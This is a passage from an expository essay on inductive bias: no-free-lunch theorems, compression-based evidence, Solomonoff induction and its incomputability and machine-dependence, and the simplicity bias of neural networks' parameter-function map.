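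Their theorem concerns *n* examples with random labels from *C* classes. With a classifier as the compressor, the file consists of the classifier plus its total log loss. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so the two parts together must come to nearly n log₂ C bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* therefore has an average log loss, in bits per label, of at least

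log₂ C − [ K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c ] / n,

where K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier and *c* is a small constant. With two classes and a million examples, a classifier of 10,000 bits cannot get below about 0.99 bits per label, with 99 per cent confidence, and guessing costs 1 bit. This is its loss on the training examples themselves. On random data, a classifier much smaller than the data cannot even fit what it has seen.

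To show that real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues used the standard program bzip2 to compress Amazon reviews and the LibriSpeech collection of recorded speech. Including the decompression program, the compressed files came to 393.2 megabytes for the reviews and 8.36 gigabytes for the speech. When they shuffled the data at random before compressing it, the totals rose to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. They calculated that the probability of uniformly random text compressing as well as the reviews is below 10^−1,292,913,987.

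They then used trained networks to compress the labels in tables from the OpenML repository and in two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They balanced the classes in the tables so that a network would gain nothing by always guessing the most common label. Even with the network and its code included, the compressed files for the photographs and for most of the tables were much smaller than random labels would allow.

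Convolutional networks are designed for pictures and look for the same small patterns all over them. In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues gave these networks tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, writing each feature into one pixel and filling the spare pixels with zeros. The networks classified new rows well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other. The researchers also compressed the trained networks and used the compressed lengths to calculate a limit on the error, by a theorem similar to McAllester's. The limit nearly matched the measured error, and they conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the networks' success.

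That conclusion is a little too strong, because the training method encouraged short descriptions by letting the weights vary in only 250 to 2,000 randomly chosen directions and then rounding them. The result does show that short solutions exist for these tables and that an image network can find them.

### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models assign higher probability to simpler sequences. They generated number sequences from formulas that combined 2 and the position *i* using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in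 the largest version, with 175 billion weights, than in the smaller versions.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. They generated a million strings of ten binary symbols, using new random weights for each string, and measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. A string of ten 0s has complexity 1, and a string that alternates 0 and 1 has complexity 2. The untrained models produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones. They also predicted the next symbol better than chance when the string was simple, although their average accuracy over all strings must be exactly one half.

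The effect was much weaker on strings of 100 symbols. Across 100,000 samples from each source, the mean complexity was 98.36 for uniformly random strings and 98.00 for the smallest untrained GPT-2. This difference is far too large to be chance, but it is less than half of one per cent. After training, the means for three sizes of GPT-2 were 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34, so nearly all of the preference at this length came from the training data. The complexity measure also captures only one kind of simplicity, repetition.

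### Choosing a learner automatically

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that an expert has to choose a suitable learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a computer could make the choice. If it picked whichever of 100 million models did best on 20,000 held-out examples, that model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error, with more than 99 per cent confidence. This holds only if the new data come from the same source as the held-out examples, and it does not guarantee that any of the models is good.

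They also combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT-B/16, and added a penalty for relying on the larger. GoogLeNet alone classified 93.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 69.8 per cent on the much bigger ImageNet collection. ViT-B/16 alone scored 72.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 81.1 on ImageNet. The combination scored 93.9 and 81.1, matching the better network on each. But on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0 per cent, three points below GoogLeNet alone. All three collections consist of photographs, so the experiment shows that one learner can handle small and large data sets, but it doesn't test whether that learner can handle different kinds of signal.

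### Simple in which language?

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings. They object that any argument from the success of networks so far faces the same difficulty as learning from earlier problems, since the next data set need not resemble the previous ones. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove facts about real data mathematically. Engineers can work without such proof, as every empirical science does, but the original bias remains unjustified.

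Goldblum and colleagues used three measures of complexity: the length of a Python program, of an arithmetic formula and of a repeating block. Each depends on a choice of description language. For any assignment of probabilities, there is a language in which more probable objects have shorter descriptions, because probabilities also define code lengths. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that any predictor therefore has a simplicity bias in some language.

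In the example with 19 numbers, if the language had a one-letter name for the cubic, the shortest way to describe f(x) = x might be as that cubic minus (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The cubic would then be simpler than the straight line. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to ask which kinds of data a network's bias suits than to treat that bias as an approximation to a universal standard of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues, however, defend a universal standard, a version of Solomonoff induction that favours programs that are short for someone with access to all existing information.

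### What the theorem rules out

Wolpert concluded from his results that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks the method with the fewest errors on held-out data, would then be no more justified than picking the method with the most. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion, arguing that giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, and that Wolpert never justified this assumption.

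For any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This happens when the true function differs from the first rule's predictions on the unseen inputs. A second rule that always predicts that function will make no mistakes.

Many standard methods escape the stronger conclusion because they require the user to supply a hypothesis class as well as data. One such method picks the function in the class with the fewest errors on the training examples. If the class contains *F* functions and the *n* examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

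√( ln F / 2n ).

For 361 functions and 1,000 examples, that is about 5 percentage points. Picking the function with the most training errors leads just as reliably to the worst function in the class, so there is a good reason to pick the one with the fewest. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this kind of justification as relative to the model, and adds that no class has an absolute justification. The guarantee holds for the 361 cubics as well as for the 361 lines, and it doesn't ensure that either class contains a useful function for the method to choose.

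Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that neural networks fit this account less neatly. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so choosing an architecture does not amount to a clear assumption about the data. Many settings of the network's weights fit the training examples perfectly, and the one it reaches depends on the training procedure. Its bias therefore comes from the architecture and the training together, and is not written down in advance.

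Once an engineer has fixed both, the network is a fixed rule from data to predictions, and the weaker conclusion applies to it. It will predict some signals badly that another learner would predict well, so the claim that a network can learn literally any signal is false. But the theorem does not identify those signals or show that anyone will ever encounter one. Hassabis could therefore concede the point to LeCun with little damage to his own conjecture, which covers only patterns found in nature.

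## Solomonoff induction and the limits of a universal predictor

If every learner needs an inductive bias, one option is to make the bias as broad as possible. Solomonoff induction does this by averaging the predictions of all programs. On any data, it predicts almost as well as any predictor a computer could run, although no computer can compute this average.

### Random programs

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a string from the output of a universal Turing machine running a random program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time, with each bit chosen by a fair coin toss, and cannot erase what it has printed. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. Given x, the predictor assigns a probability of M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

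Short programs contribute most to these probabilities, because a given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^−n. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of 0s, which two lines of Python can print forever. If such a program takes 100 bits in the machine's language, a million 0s have a probability of at least 2^−100, compared with 2^−1,000,000 for a fair coin.

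The same predictor is also an average of many others, as Ebtekar and colleagues show. A universal machine can imitate any other machine once it has read a code for it. If the code for machine *i* is cᵢ bits long, the random bits begin with that code with probability 2^(−cᵢ). The bits after the code are still random, and they become the input of machine *i*. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that machine *i*, fed with random bits, prints something that begins with x. Adding up all the machines gives

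M(x) = Σ 2^(−cᵢ) νᵢ(x).

This is a mixture predictor, which weights each member by its prior credibility and by how well it has predicted so far. Some of the machines use their random input to simulate chance, so the mixture includes a simulation of the person with the two hidden coins.

### A mixture of three programs

The full mixture has infinitely many members, but three are enough to show how it learns. In this example, "always 0" has weight 1/4, "alternate 0 and 1" has 1/8, and a fair coin has 1/8. The other half of the weight belongs to programs that never print anything.

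Suppose the sequence begins 0101. The first 0 fits all three programs, but the 1 after it eliminates "always 0". The alternating program gave all four symbols a probability of 1, so it keeps its 1/8. The coin gave them a probability of 1/16, which reduces its share to 1/128. The alternating program is now 16 times as credible as the coin, with a posterior probability of 16/17. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is

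16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34.

If a 1 appears instead, the alternating program drops out too, and the mixture will treat everything that follows as coin tosses.

The mixture gave 0101 a total probability of 1/8 + 1/128, or 17/128, which is a log loss of 2.91 bits. If the alternation continues, the coin's share shrinks towards zero, but the total never falls below 1/8, so the mixture's total log loss on this pattern never exceeds 3 bits.

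### How much the mixture can lose

The same reasoning works for every member of every mixture. The regret of a predictor is the extra loss it suffers compared with a chosen rival on the same data. If a mixture ξ gives rival νᵢ the weight wᵢ, then

ξ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

log₂ 1/ξ(x) − log₂ 1/νᵢ(x) ≤ log₂ 1/wᵢ.

The first line holds because the other terms of the sum cannot be negative, and the second follows by taking logarithms. In Solomonoff's mixture wᵢ is 2^(−cᵢ), so the regret is at most cᵢ bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) equates the length of the shortest such code with the rival's Kolmogorov complexity on the chosen machine. A rival with a code of 10,000 bits can therefore outperform the mixture by at most 10,000 bits, however long the data are.

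Solomonoff published a related bound on the predictions themselves in 1978. Suppose a computable source μ generates the sequence, such as the person with the two coins. Let sₜ be the true probability that symbol *t* is a 1, given the symbols before it, and let mₜ be the probability that the mixture gives it. Then, averaged over the sequences that the source might produce,

Σ (mₜ − sₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ),

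where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. This follows from the regret bound, because an error of *d* in a probability costs at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average. Some authors add up the squared errors for both symbols, 0 and 1, which doubles the constant to ln 2. The formula also takes K(μ) to be the length of the source's code in the mixture. Other definitions of complexity differ from this by an amount that depends on the machine.

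If a 200-bit code described the two coins, the squared errors would add up to at most about 69. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the mixture could be wrong by that much on at most about 6,900 tosses, however many tosses there were. The bound does not limit how late those errors come.

Sterkenburg points out that taking the source to be computable is itself an assumption about the world, though a broad one, and that it is hard to check. The regret bound holds without this assumption because it compares predictors with each other on any data, including data from a source that no program could simulate.

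### Putnam's diagonal argument

If a computer could run this predictor, it would come close to justifying the word "any" in claims about universal learning. But in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that rules out any computable predictor with the same guarantee. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction.

For any computable predictor P, a program can generate a binary sequence that P predicts badly. At each step, the program runs P on the sequence so far to get its probability that the next symbol is a 1. If that probability is below 1/2, the program makes the next symbol a 1. Otherwise, it makes it a 0. P therefore gives every symbol a probability of at most 1/2 and loses at least 1 bit per symbol. The sequence is computable, so a rival predictor can use the same program to predict every symbol with certainty and lose nothing. P's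 regret relative to this rival grows without limit, by at least 1 bit per symbol.

For the mixture of three programs, the construction gives a 1 followed by endless 0s. The 1 eliminates both patterned programs, and the coin gives every later 0 a probability of 1/2, so the mixture never learns this simple sequence. Adding a program for "a 1 and then 0s" would fix this, but the enlarged mixture would have a new diagonal sequence that it could not learn.

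The argument applies to neural networks, since a network running on a digital computer is a computable predictor even if it keeps training while it predicts. For any such network, there is a computable sequence for which every prediction is wrong. It would be strange to find that sequence in nature, because the rule that generates it contains a complete copy of the network.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) observed that practical general-purpose predictors, such as the Lempel–Ziv method used in file compression, learn some complex sequences but not others. He asked whether an elegant computable predictor could at least be universal over large sets of simple sequences. For any computable predictor P, adding a few lines to P gives a program that generates a sequence P cannot learn. This program is hardly longer than P, so a predictor that learns every sequence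 with a program of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long itself.

### A weaker kind of computability

M escapes Putnam's argument because it is not computable. It is not computable because some programs run for a long time before they print anything, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that never will. Solomonoff's 1964 paper was not fully rigorous on such points, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the theory its exact form. Sterkenburg presents Levin's framework as an attempt to relax the computability requirement just enough to allow a universal predictor.

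A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and when one of them prints x, it adds that program's probability to a running total. The total never exceeds M(x) and eventually comes as close to it as desired, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment. A function that a computer can approximate this way is called semi-computable.

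The framework also lets probabilities add up to less than 1. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) together can fall short of M(x). Functions with such a shortfall are called semi-measures. In the mixture of three programs, half of the weight is on printing nothing, so there is already a shortfall at the first symbol.

These two changes avoid the contradiction. M belongs to the class of semi-computable semi-measures and loses at most a fixed number of bits to any other member. Putnam's construction requires determining whether a predicted probability is below 1/2 before choosing the opposite outcome. Estimates from below can't settle this, because a program that has produced no output so far may still produce some and raise a low estimate.

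Making a prediction, however, requires dividing M(x1) by M(x). Both estimates rise as the computation goes on, so their ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are not even semi-computable. If they were, one could compute a sequence by writing 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rises above 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating this forever. The estimate must pass 1/2 each time, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, and the predictor learns every computable sequence. But the predictor gives each 0 in the constructed sequence a probability below 1/2, so it never learns that sequence, which is a contradiction.

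Although Solomonoff's predictions are not computable, a computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value. A later estimate may still be worse than an earlier one, and anyone using them has to stop at some point and act on the latest. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could determine this, no computer can make the prediction. Admitting every predictor whose estimates eventually settle doesn't help either, because a version of the diagonal argument works for that class too.

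Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists. He adds that anyone willing to give up computability has little reason to prefer M, because a plain average over all computable probability distributions is simpler to define and has no shortfall. His argument doesn't challenge the mathematics of the regret bound. M could still be useful as an ideal for judging real predictors, but that ideal depends on the choice of universal machine.

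### The choice of machine

By the invariance theorem, which McAllester explained in terms of compilers, the choice of machine changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Sterkenburg warns that the meaning of this result depends on whether the machines or the sequence is fixed first. The difference per symbol between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, but someone who starts with a fixed sequence can choose machines that make the difference as large as they like.

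Neth calls some universal machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things already observed if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. In Python, the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than the one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. Suppose the first takes 20 bits on some machine and the second 60. After ten 0s, the first program is then 2^40 times as credible as the second. On a machine with the switch built into its language, the lengths could be reversed, and after the same ten 0s the predictor would assign nearly all its probability to a 1 coming next. An eleventh 0 would eliminate the switching program, and the predictor's total loss on endless 0s could never exceed 60 bits, but this bound doesn't help someone who has to act after only ten observations.

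In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed universal machines that behave much worse. One of their tricks is easy to adapt to prediction. The machine reads *m* extra bits before the program, runs the program as usual, and flips each of the first *m* output symbols for which the corresponding extra bit is 1. When the extra bits are random, the predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities for each of the first *m* symbols, whatever the data. The machine is still universal, because any ordinary program runs on it unchanged after *m* zeros. If *m* is a million, the invariance theorem's constant is a million bits, and the predictor learns nothing useful from the first million symbols.

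Such a machine needs a long compiler, so a limit on the compiler's length would exclude it. That protection fails for agents, which choose actions as well as making predictions. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture to find the actions with the highest expected reward. They constructed a machine that gives most of the weight to a world in which the agent receives no further reward once it departs from a fixed policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small fraction ε of the maximum, so it never learns that departing would not end its rewards. For an ε of 0.01, the compiler that runs ordinary programs on this machine needs only about 7 bits.

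A 7-bit compiler can add at most 7 bits to a pure predictor's loss, because the predictor receives the next symbol regardless of what it predicted. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so the good bounds for Solomonoff induction do not carry over to agents.

Nobody has found a convincing way to choose one universal machine. Leike and Hutter recount an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined jumping at random between machines, with jumps more likely when the compiler is shorter. He looked for a stable long-run distribution over the machines, but none exists. Averaging over all universal machines does not work either. Young proves that any such average is another Solomonoff mixture, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

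*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the mixture is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well on every source and better on at least one. Raising the weight of one source improves predictions for that source and probably worsens them for others, but the new mixture is also Pareto-optimal. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

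### Two replies that conflict

The main complaints about Solomonoff induction are that the choice of machine is arbitrary and that no computer can run the predictor. Defenders reply that predictors based on different machines almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, and that a computer can approximate the predictor, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both replies.

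The convergence theorem requires each predictor to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the other. Solomonoff's predictors satisfy this condition because each includes all the others. Putnam's argument shows that a computable approximation gives zero probability to at least one computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. For example, a predictor that always gives the next symbol a 1/2 chance of being 0 gives an endless run of 0s probability zero, since the probability halves with every symbol. Another computable predictor might put half its weight on "always 0". If only 0s appear, the second predictor's probability for the next 0 will approach 1, while the first's will stay at 1/2.

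Defenders could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences. This would restore convergence but require assuming that certain computable sequences never occur, which universal induction was meant to avoid. They could also say that a reasoner's real beliefs follow Solomonoff's predictor, and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth doubts that any physical reasoner can hold beliefs it cannot compute.

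The dilemma removes the guarantee that approximations will agree, but it does not prove that they disagree in practice. Two careful approximations might make the same predictions on all the data anyone ever collects. If they do, it will be because they share a bias that the theory of universal induction does not supply.

### The gold standard

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that his theory, though incomputable, "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Rathmanner and Hutter defended the same view in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. In their abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), they claim that the theory handles several puzzles, including the confirmation problem, better than its competitors do.

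The puzzle is how a finite number of observations can support a law about all cases. A Bayesian might start by treating every long-run frequency of 0s as equally likely. After a million 0s, they would be nearly sure that the next symbol is a 0, but would still give zero probability to every future symbol being a 0. The mixture of three programs avoids this problem because it gives the law itself some prior probability. After only four 0s, the probability of "always 0" is 32/33.

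The theory would serve as an ideal that real systems can approach but never reach. One approximation divides the computer's time among programs as Levin's search does. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it competes well with every short, fast rival. However, like Levin's search, it slows down exponentially as the rival's code gets longer. More time brings the approximation closer to the ideal, and on this view progress in machine learning might consist of similar steps.

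Sterkenburg replies that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so the claim that machine learning is approaching this gold standard doesn't narrow down which methods it uses. For any such method, there is a universal machine on which it is the only program that produces any output within a given time limit. If Solomonoff's predictor for that machine is cut off at that limit, it is identical to the method. Even a program that gives 0 a probability of 0.9 at every step, whatever the data, therefore counts as an approximation.

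Sterkenburg finds the theory no more useful as advice. The reason to use Solomonoff's predictor is its universality, which every computable approximation lacks. That leaves only the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He also questions whether the theory supports giving simpler hypotheses more weight, as its supporters would advise. If the random programs are generated by flipping a biased coin instead of a fair one, a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone, yet the resulting class of predictors, taken over all universal machines, is the same. The proof of the regret bound relies on every rival predictor having some weight, but not on short programs having more.

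This reply is decisive against anyone who does not name a machine. If someone fixes a machine in advance, it makes sense to ask how close a given method comes to that machine's predictor, and most methods will not come close. The defender then has to explain why that machine sets the right standard.

### A machine with everything the learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues offer such an explanation. They ask which predictors a particular learner could actually obtain, instead of looking for a machine that measures simplicity in itself. Their universal machine still runs a random program, but the program can also read a second input tape, which holds all the information available to the learner, such as notes, software, earlier data and a copy of the web. They call the machine together with this tape the learner's information vantage point.

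The tape changes which programs are short. A program that prints *Hamlet* needs only a pointer if the play is on the tape, instead of having to contain the text in compressed form. The tape also holds interpreters for existing programming languages, so a short program can switch to whichever language suits the task. But adding data does not always make a text easier to reach. A library of all possible books would be useless, because directions to one of its books would be as long as the book.

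Their main theorem concerns the regret of this predictor. Write L(q) for its loss on some data when its tape holds the information *q*, and L(q, p) for its loss when the tape also holds *p*, the complete code of a rival. Then

L(q) − (loss of the rival) ≤ L(q) − L(q, p) + a constant,

where the constant depends only on the underlying machine. The reason is that a predictor with the rival's code on its tape can run the rival as one of its own programs, so L(q, p) exceeds the rival's loss by at most a constant. The difference L(q) − L(q, p) measures how much the rival's code reveals about the data beyond what the learner already knew.

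If the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a rival predictor with the results written into its code loses nothing, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of information about the tosses. If a rival's code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to the data, the new bound allows it to win by no more than the constant, whereas the earlier bound, based on code length, would have allowed it to win by a million bits.

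A second theorem limits how much of the missing information clever design can be expected to create. Suppose a program of *r* bits uses the learner's tape and random bits to write new predictors. On average, the code it writes contains at most about *r* bits of information about the data that the learner did not have. The probability of exceeding that limit by 20 bits through luck is below one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that all physical processes, including the work of engineers, are computable. If so, nobody can expect to design a predictor that does much better than the universal one without new information about the data.

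This gives people a reason to prefer the straight line to the cubic in the example with 19 numbers, although the two functions were formally on a par in the counting argument. The line is more accessible because people can now easily write a method that settles on f(x) = x after a single example, f(4) = 4. To settle on that particular cubic, a method needs all three examples, or code that already contains equivalent information.

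Under this answer, no accessible rival will do much better than the predictor, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that all of them, including the predictor, might do badly. They also derive a bound for data from a computable source, but they consider it weaker because the learner has no information that rules out a very complex source.

The constants still depend on the underlying machine, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on one for which they are small. Anyone who prefers another machine can put an interpreter for it on the tape, and their programs then need only a pointer to it. This convention is sensible and removes most of the room for gruesome machines in a community that shares its information, but it does not justify the contents of the tape. A learner whose stored information singled out the cubic would find the cubic accessible, and the theorem would hold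 for that learner too.

The theorem does not cover rivals that revise their predictions forever. One such rival could approximate the universal predictor's probabilities closely enough to produce that predictor's diagonal sequence, and then predict the sequence perfectly. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this would take an extremely long time. If the rival has a time limit, the theorem applies again, but the bound increases by the number of bits needed to specify the limit. To gain many bits this way, the rival must run for longer than any computable function of that number of bits. Even among Turing machines with five internal states, the slowest to halt takes 47,176,870 steps.

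A more practical limitation is that the theorem applies only to log loss. An uncertain predictor can limit its log loss by giving both symbols a probability near 1/2, but many real decisions require a definite choice. If the predictor has to name the next symbol and is penalized for each mistake, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it is wrong every time. On the same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both rules are so short that their code contains almost no information about the data, so no bound of the same form can hold. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that such a sequence would never arise naturally and that some other bound covers definite choices, but they have not proved one.

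## The preference of neural networks for simple functions

Solomonoff's predictor favours simple sequences because random programs tend to print them. An untrained neural network may have a similar bias, since its weights start as random numbers and random weights produce some functions more often than others. This bias could explain why training tends to find rules that also work on new data, even though many other functions fit the training examples.

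### From random weights to functions

A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows the idea. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two weights are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. A quarter of the time both are negative, and the unit always outputs 0. Another quarter both are positive, and it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If the signs differ, the unit either copies the input with the positive weight or outputs 1 only when that input is 1 and the other is 0. This gives four more functions, each with probability 1/8. The other ten of the 16 possible functions never occur.

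*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. If the weights are drawn at random, each function *f* has a probability P(f), the fraction of draws that produce it. P(f) is a prior over functions because it doesn't depend on any training data. Solomonoff's M(x) is defined in the same way, with random programs in place of random weights.

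### Functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this prior for a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can compute almost all of them.

The researchers sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice would be about 10⁻¹⁹. Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly. The probabilities closely fitted a formula in which the *r*-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7*r*), so the most common one would appear about once in 89 samples. From this fit, the researchers estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Sampling the weights from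 a different distribution made little difference.

They measured a function's complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. A program reads the 128-bit string and splits it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came before. The complexity is the number of words times 7 (log₂ 128), averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. Strings of all 0s or all 1s have a complexity of 7 by definition. The function that copies its last input gives the string 010101…, which splits into 0, 1 and one long word that repeats them, so its complexity is 21.

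All the common functions had low complexity. The results fitted a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the measured complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. The bound requires the map itself to have a short description, to be non-linear, and to send many settings of the weights to the same function. It also assumes that the map does not mainly produce pseudorandom strings, which look complex but come from short programs. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the theory does not prove that a map is biased, only what form any bias must take. Because the bound is an upper limit, it prevents complex functions from being common, but a particular simple function may still be rare.

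A second theorem shows how such a prior can help with learning. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights give the right answer on all *m* training examples. If training picks each function that fits in proportion to its prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average error ε on new examples from the same source satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ) ] / (m − 1).

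Suppose there are 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and δ is 0.01. If the prior treats all labellings equally, P(U) is 2^−10,000 and the theorem allows an error of about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. If P(U) is 2^−1,000, the error is at most 7 per cent. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits in two classes, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated a limit of 13.4 per cent, and the measured error was 2.3 per cent. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit was 48.5 per cent and the error 32.0 per cent. The limits are loose, but they are higher for the photographs, which are harder to classify.

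### Weakening the bias

These results could not show that the preference for simplicity caused the good generalisation, because the researchers had no way to change that preference much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied the same seven-bit functions with networks of ten layers of 40 tanh units, and increased the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. Large weights put a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then no longer give similar outputs, and the preference for simple functions weakens.

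An earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), includes a proof that every function becomes equally likely as the depth, width and weight scale all go to infinity. A preference for simple functions is therefore not universal among neural networks. It depends on the activation function and the scale of the weights, and ReLU networks keep it over a wide range of scales.

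Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples, and picking one of these at random would do no better on the test inputs than guessing. When the target function was simple, networks with a weight scale of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a scale of 8. Both did badly when the target was very complex. The networks with a scale of 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, and those with a scale of 8 a more complex one.

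Yet even at a scale of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias is not enough to make the learner find a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. The networks with a scale of 1 came close to this balance. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20. The learner will then almost always find a complex function, even though each simple function is more probable than each complex one.

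In another experiment, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. The error of a learner that picked at random from the remaining functions was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and rose steadily as they relaxed the limit. For the network with a weight scale of 1, relaxing the limit hardly changed the error, because the network rarely learned complex functions anyway.

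Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also made more errors as the researchers increased the weight scale and the number of layers. The gap between networks narrowed when many training labels were wrong, which makes the target more complex. These networks are too big for anyone to calculate the full set of probabilities, so Mingard and colleagues rely on the resemblance to the seven-bit case. They also could not make the bias much stronger than in ordinary networks. They expect that a much stronger bias would make complex functions hard to learn.

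### What gradient descent adds

Engineers train networks with SGD instead of drawing random weights until a network fits the data. SGD might still find functions in roughly the proportions that random drawing would. To test this, Valle Pérez and colleagues gave the seven-bit network 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit. They trained it from many random starting points and compared how often it reached each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. They could only approximate the posterior, using a calculation for infinitely wide networks that seems to overestimate the probabilities. The training frequencies agreed closely with these estimates, with some scatter, for two variants of gradient descent, but the match was much worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights in the calculation.

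*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compares the probability that a network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) arrives at a given function with the probability that randomly sampled parameters produce that function, given that they fit the training data. It reports a strong correlation between the two for a range of architectures and data sets. The remaining differences depended on settings such as the batch size and the learning rate.

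Mingard and colleagues also predicted the outcome of training from the prior and the data, without running SGD. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting *m* random examples. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. Combining these probabilities with the prior gave a good approximation to the complexities of the functions that trained networks found, for several targets and training set sizes.

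Evidence also comes from methods that don't use SGD. In the limit of infinite width, a network becomes a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, and this process often generalises nearly as well as the trained network. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD cannot be the main reason networks generalise at all, though its settings can change accuracy by a few percentage points.

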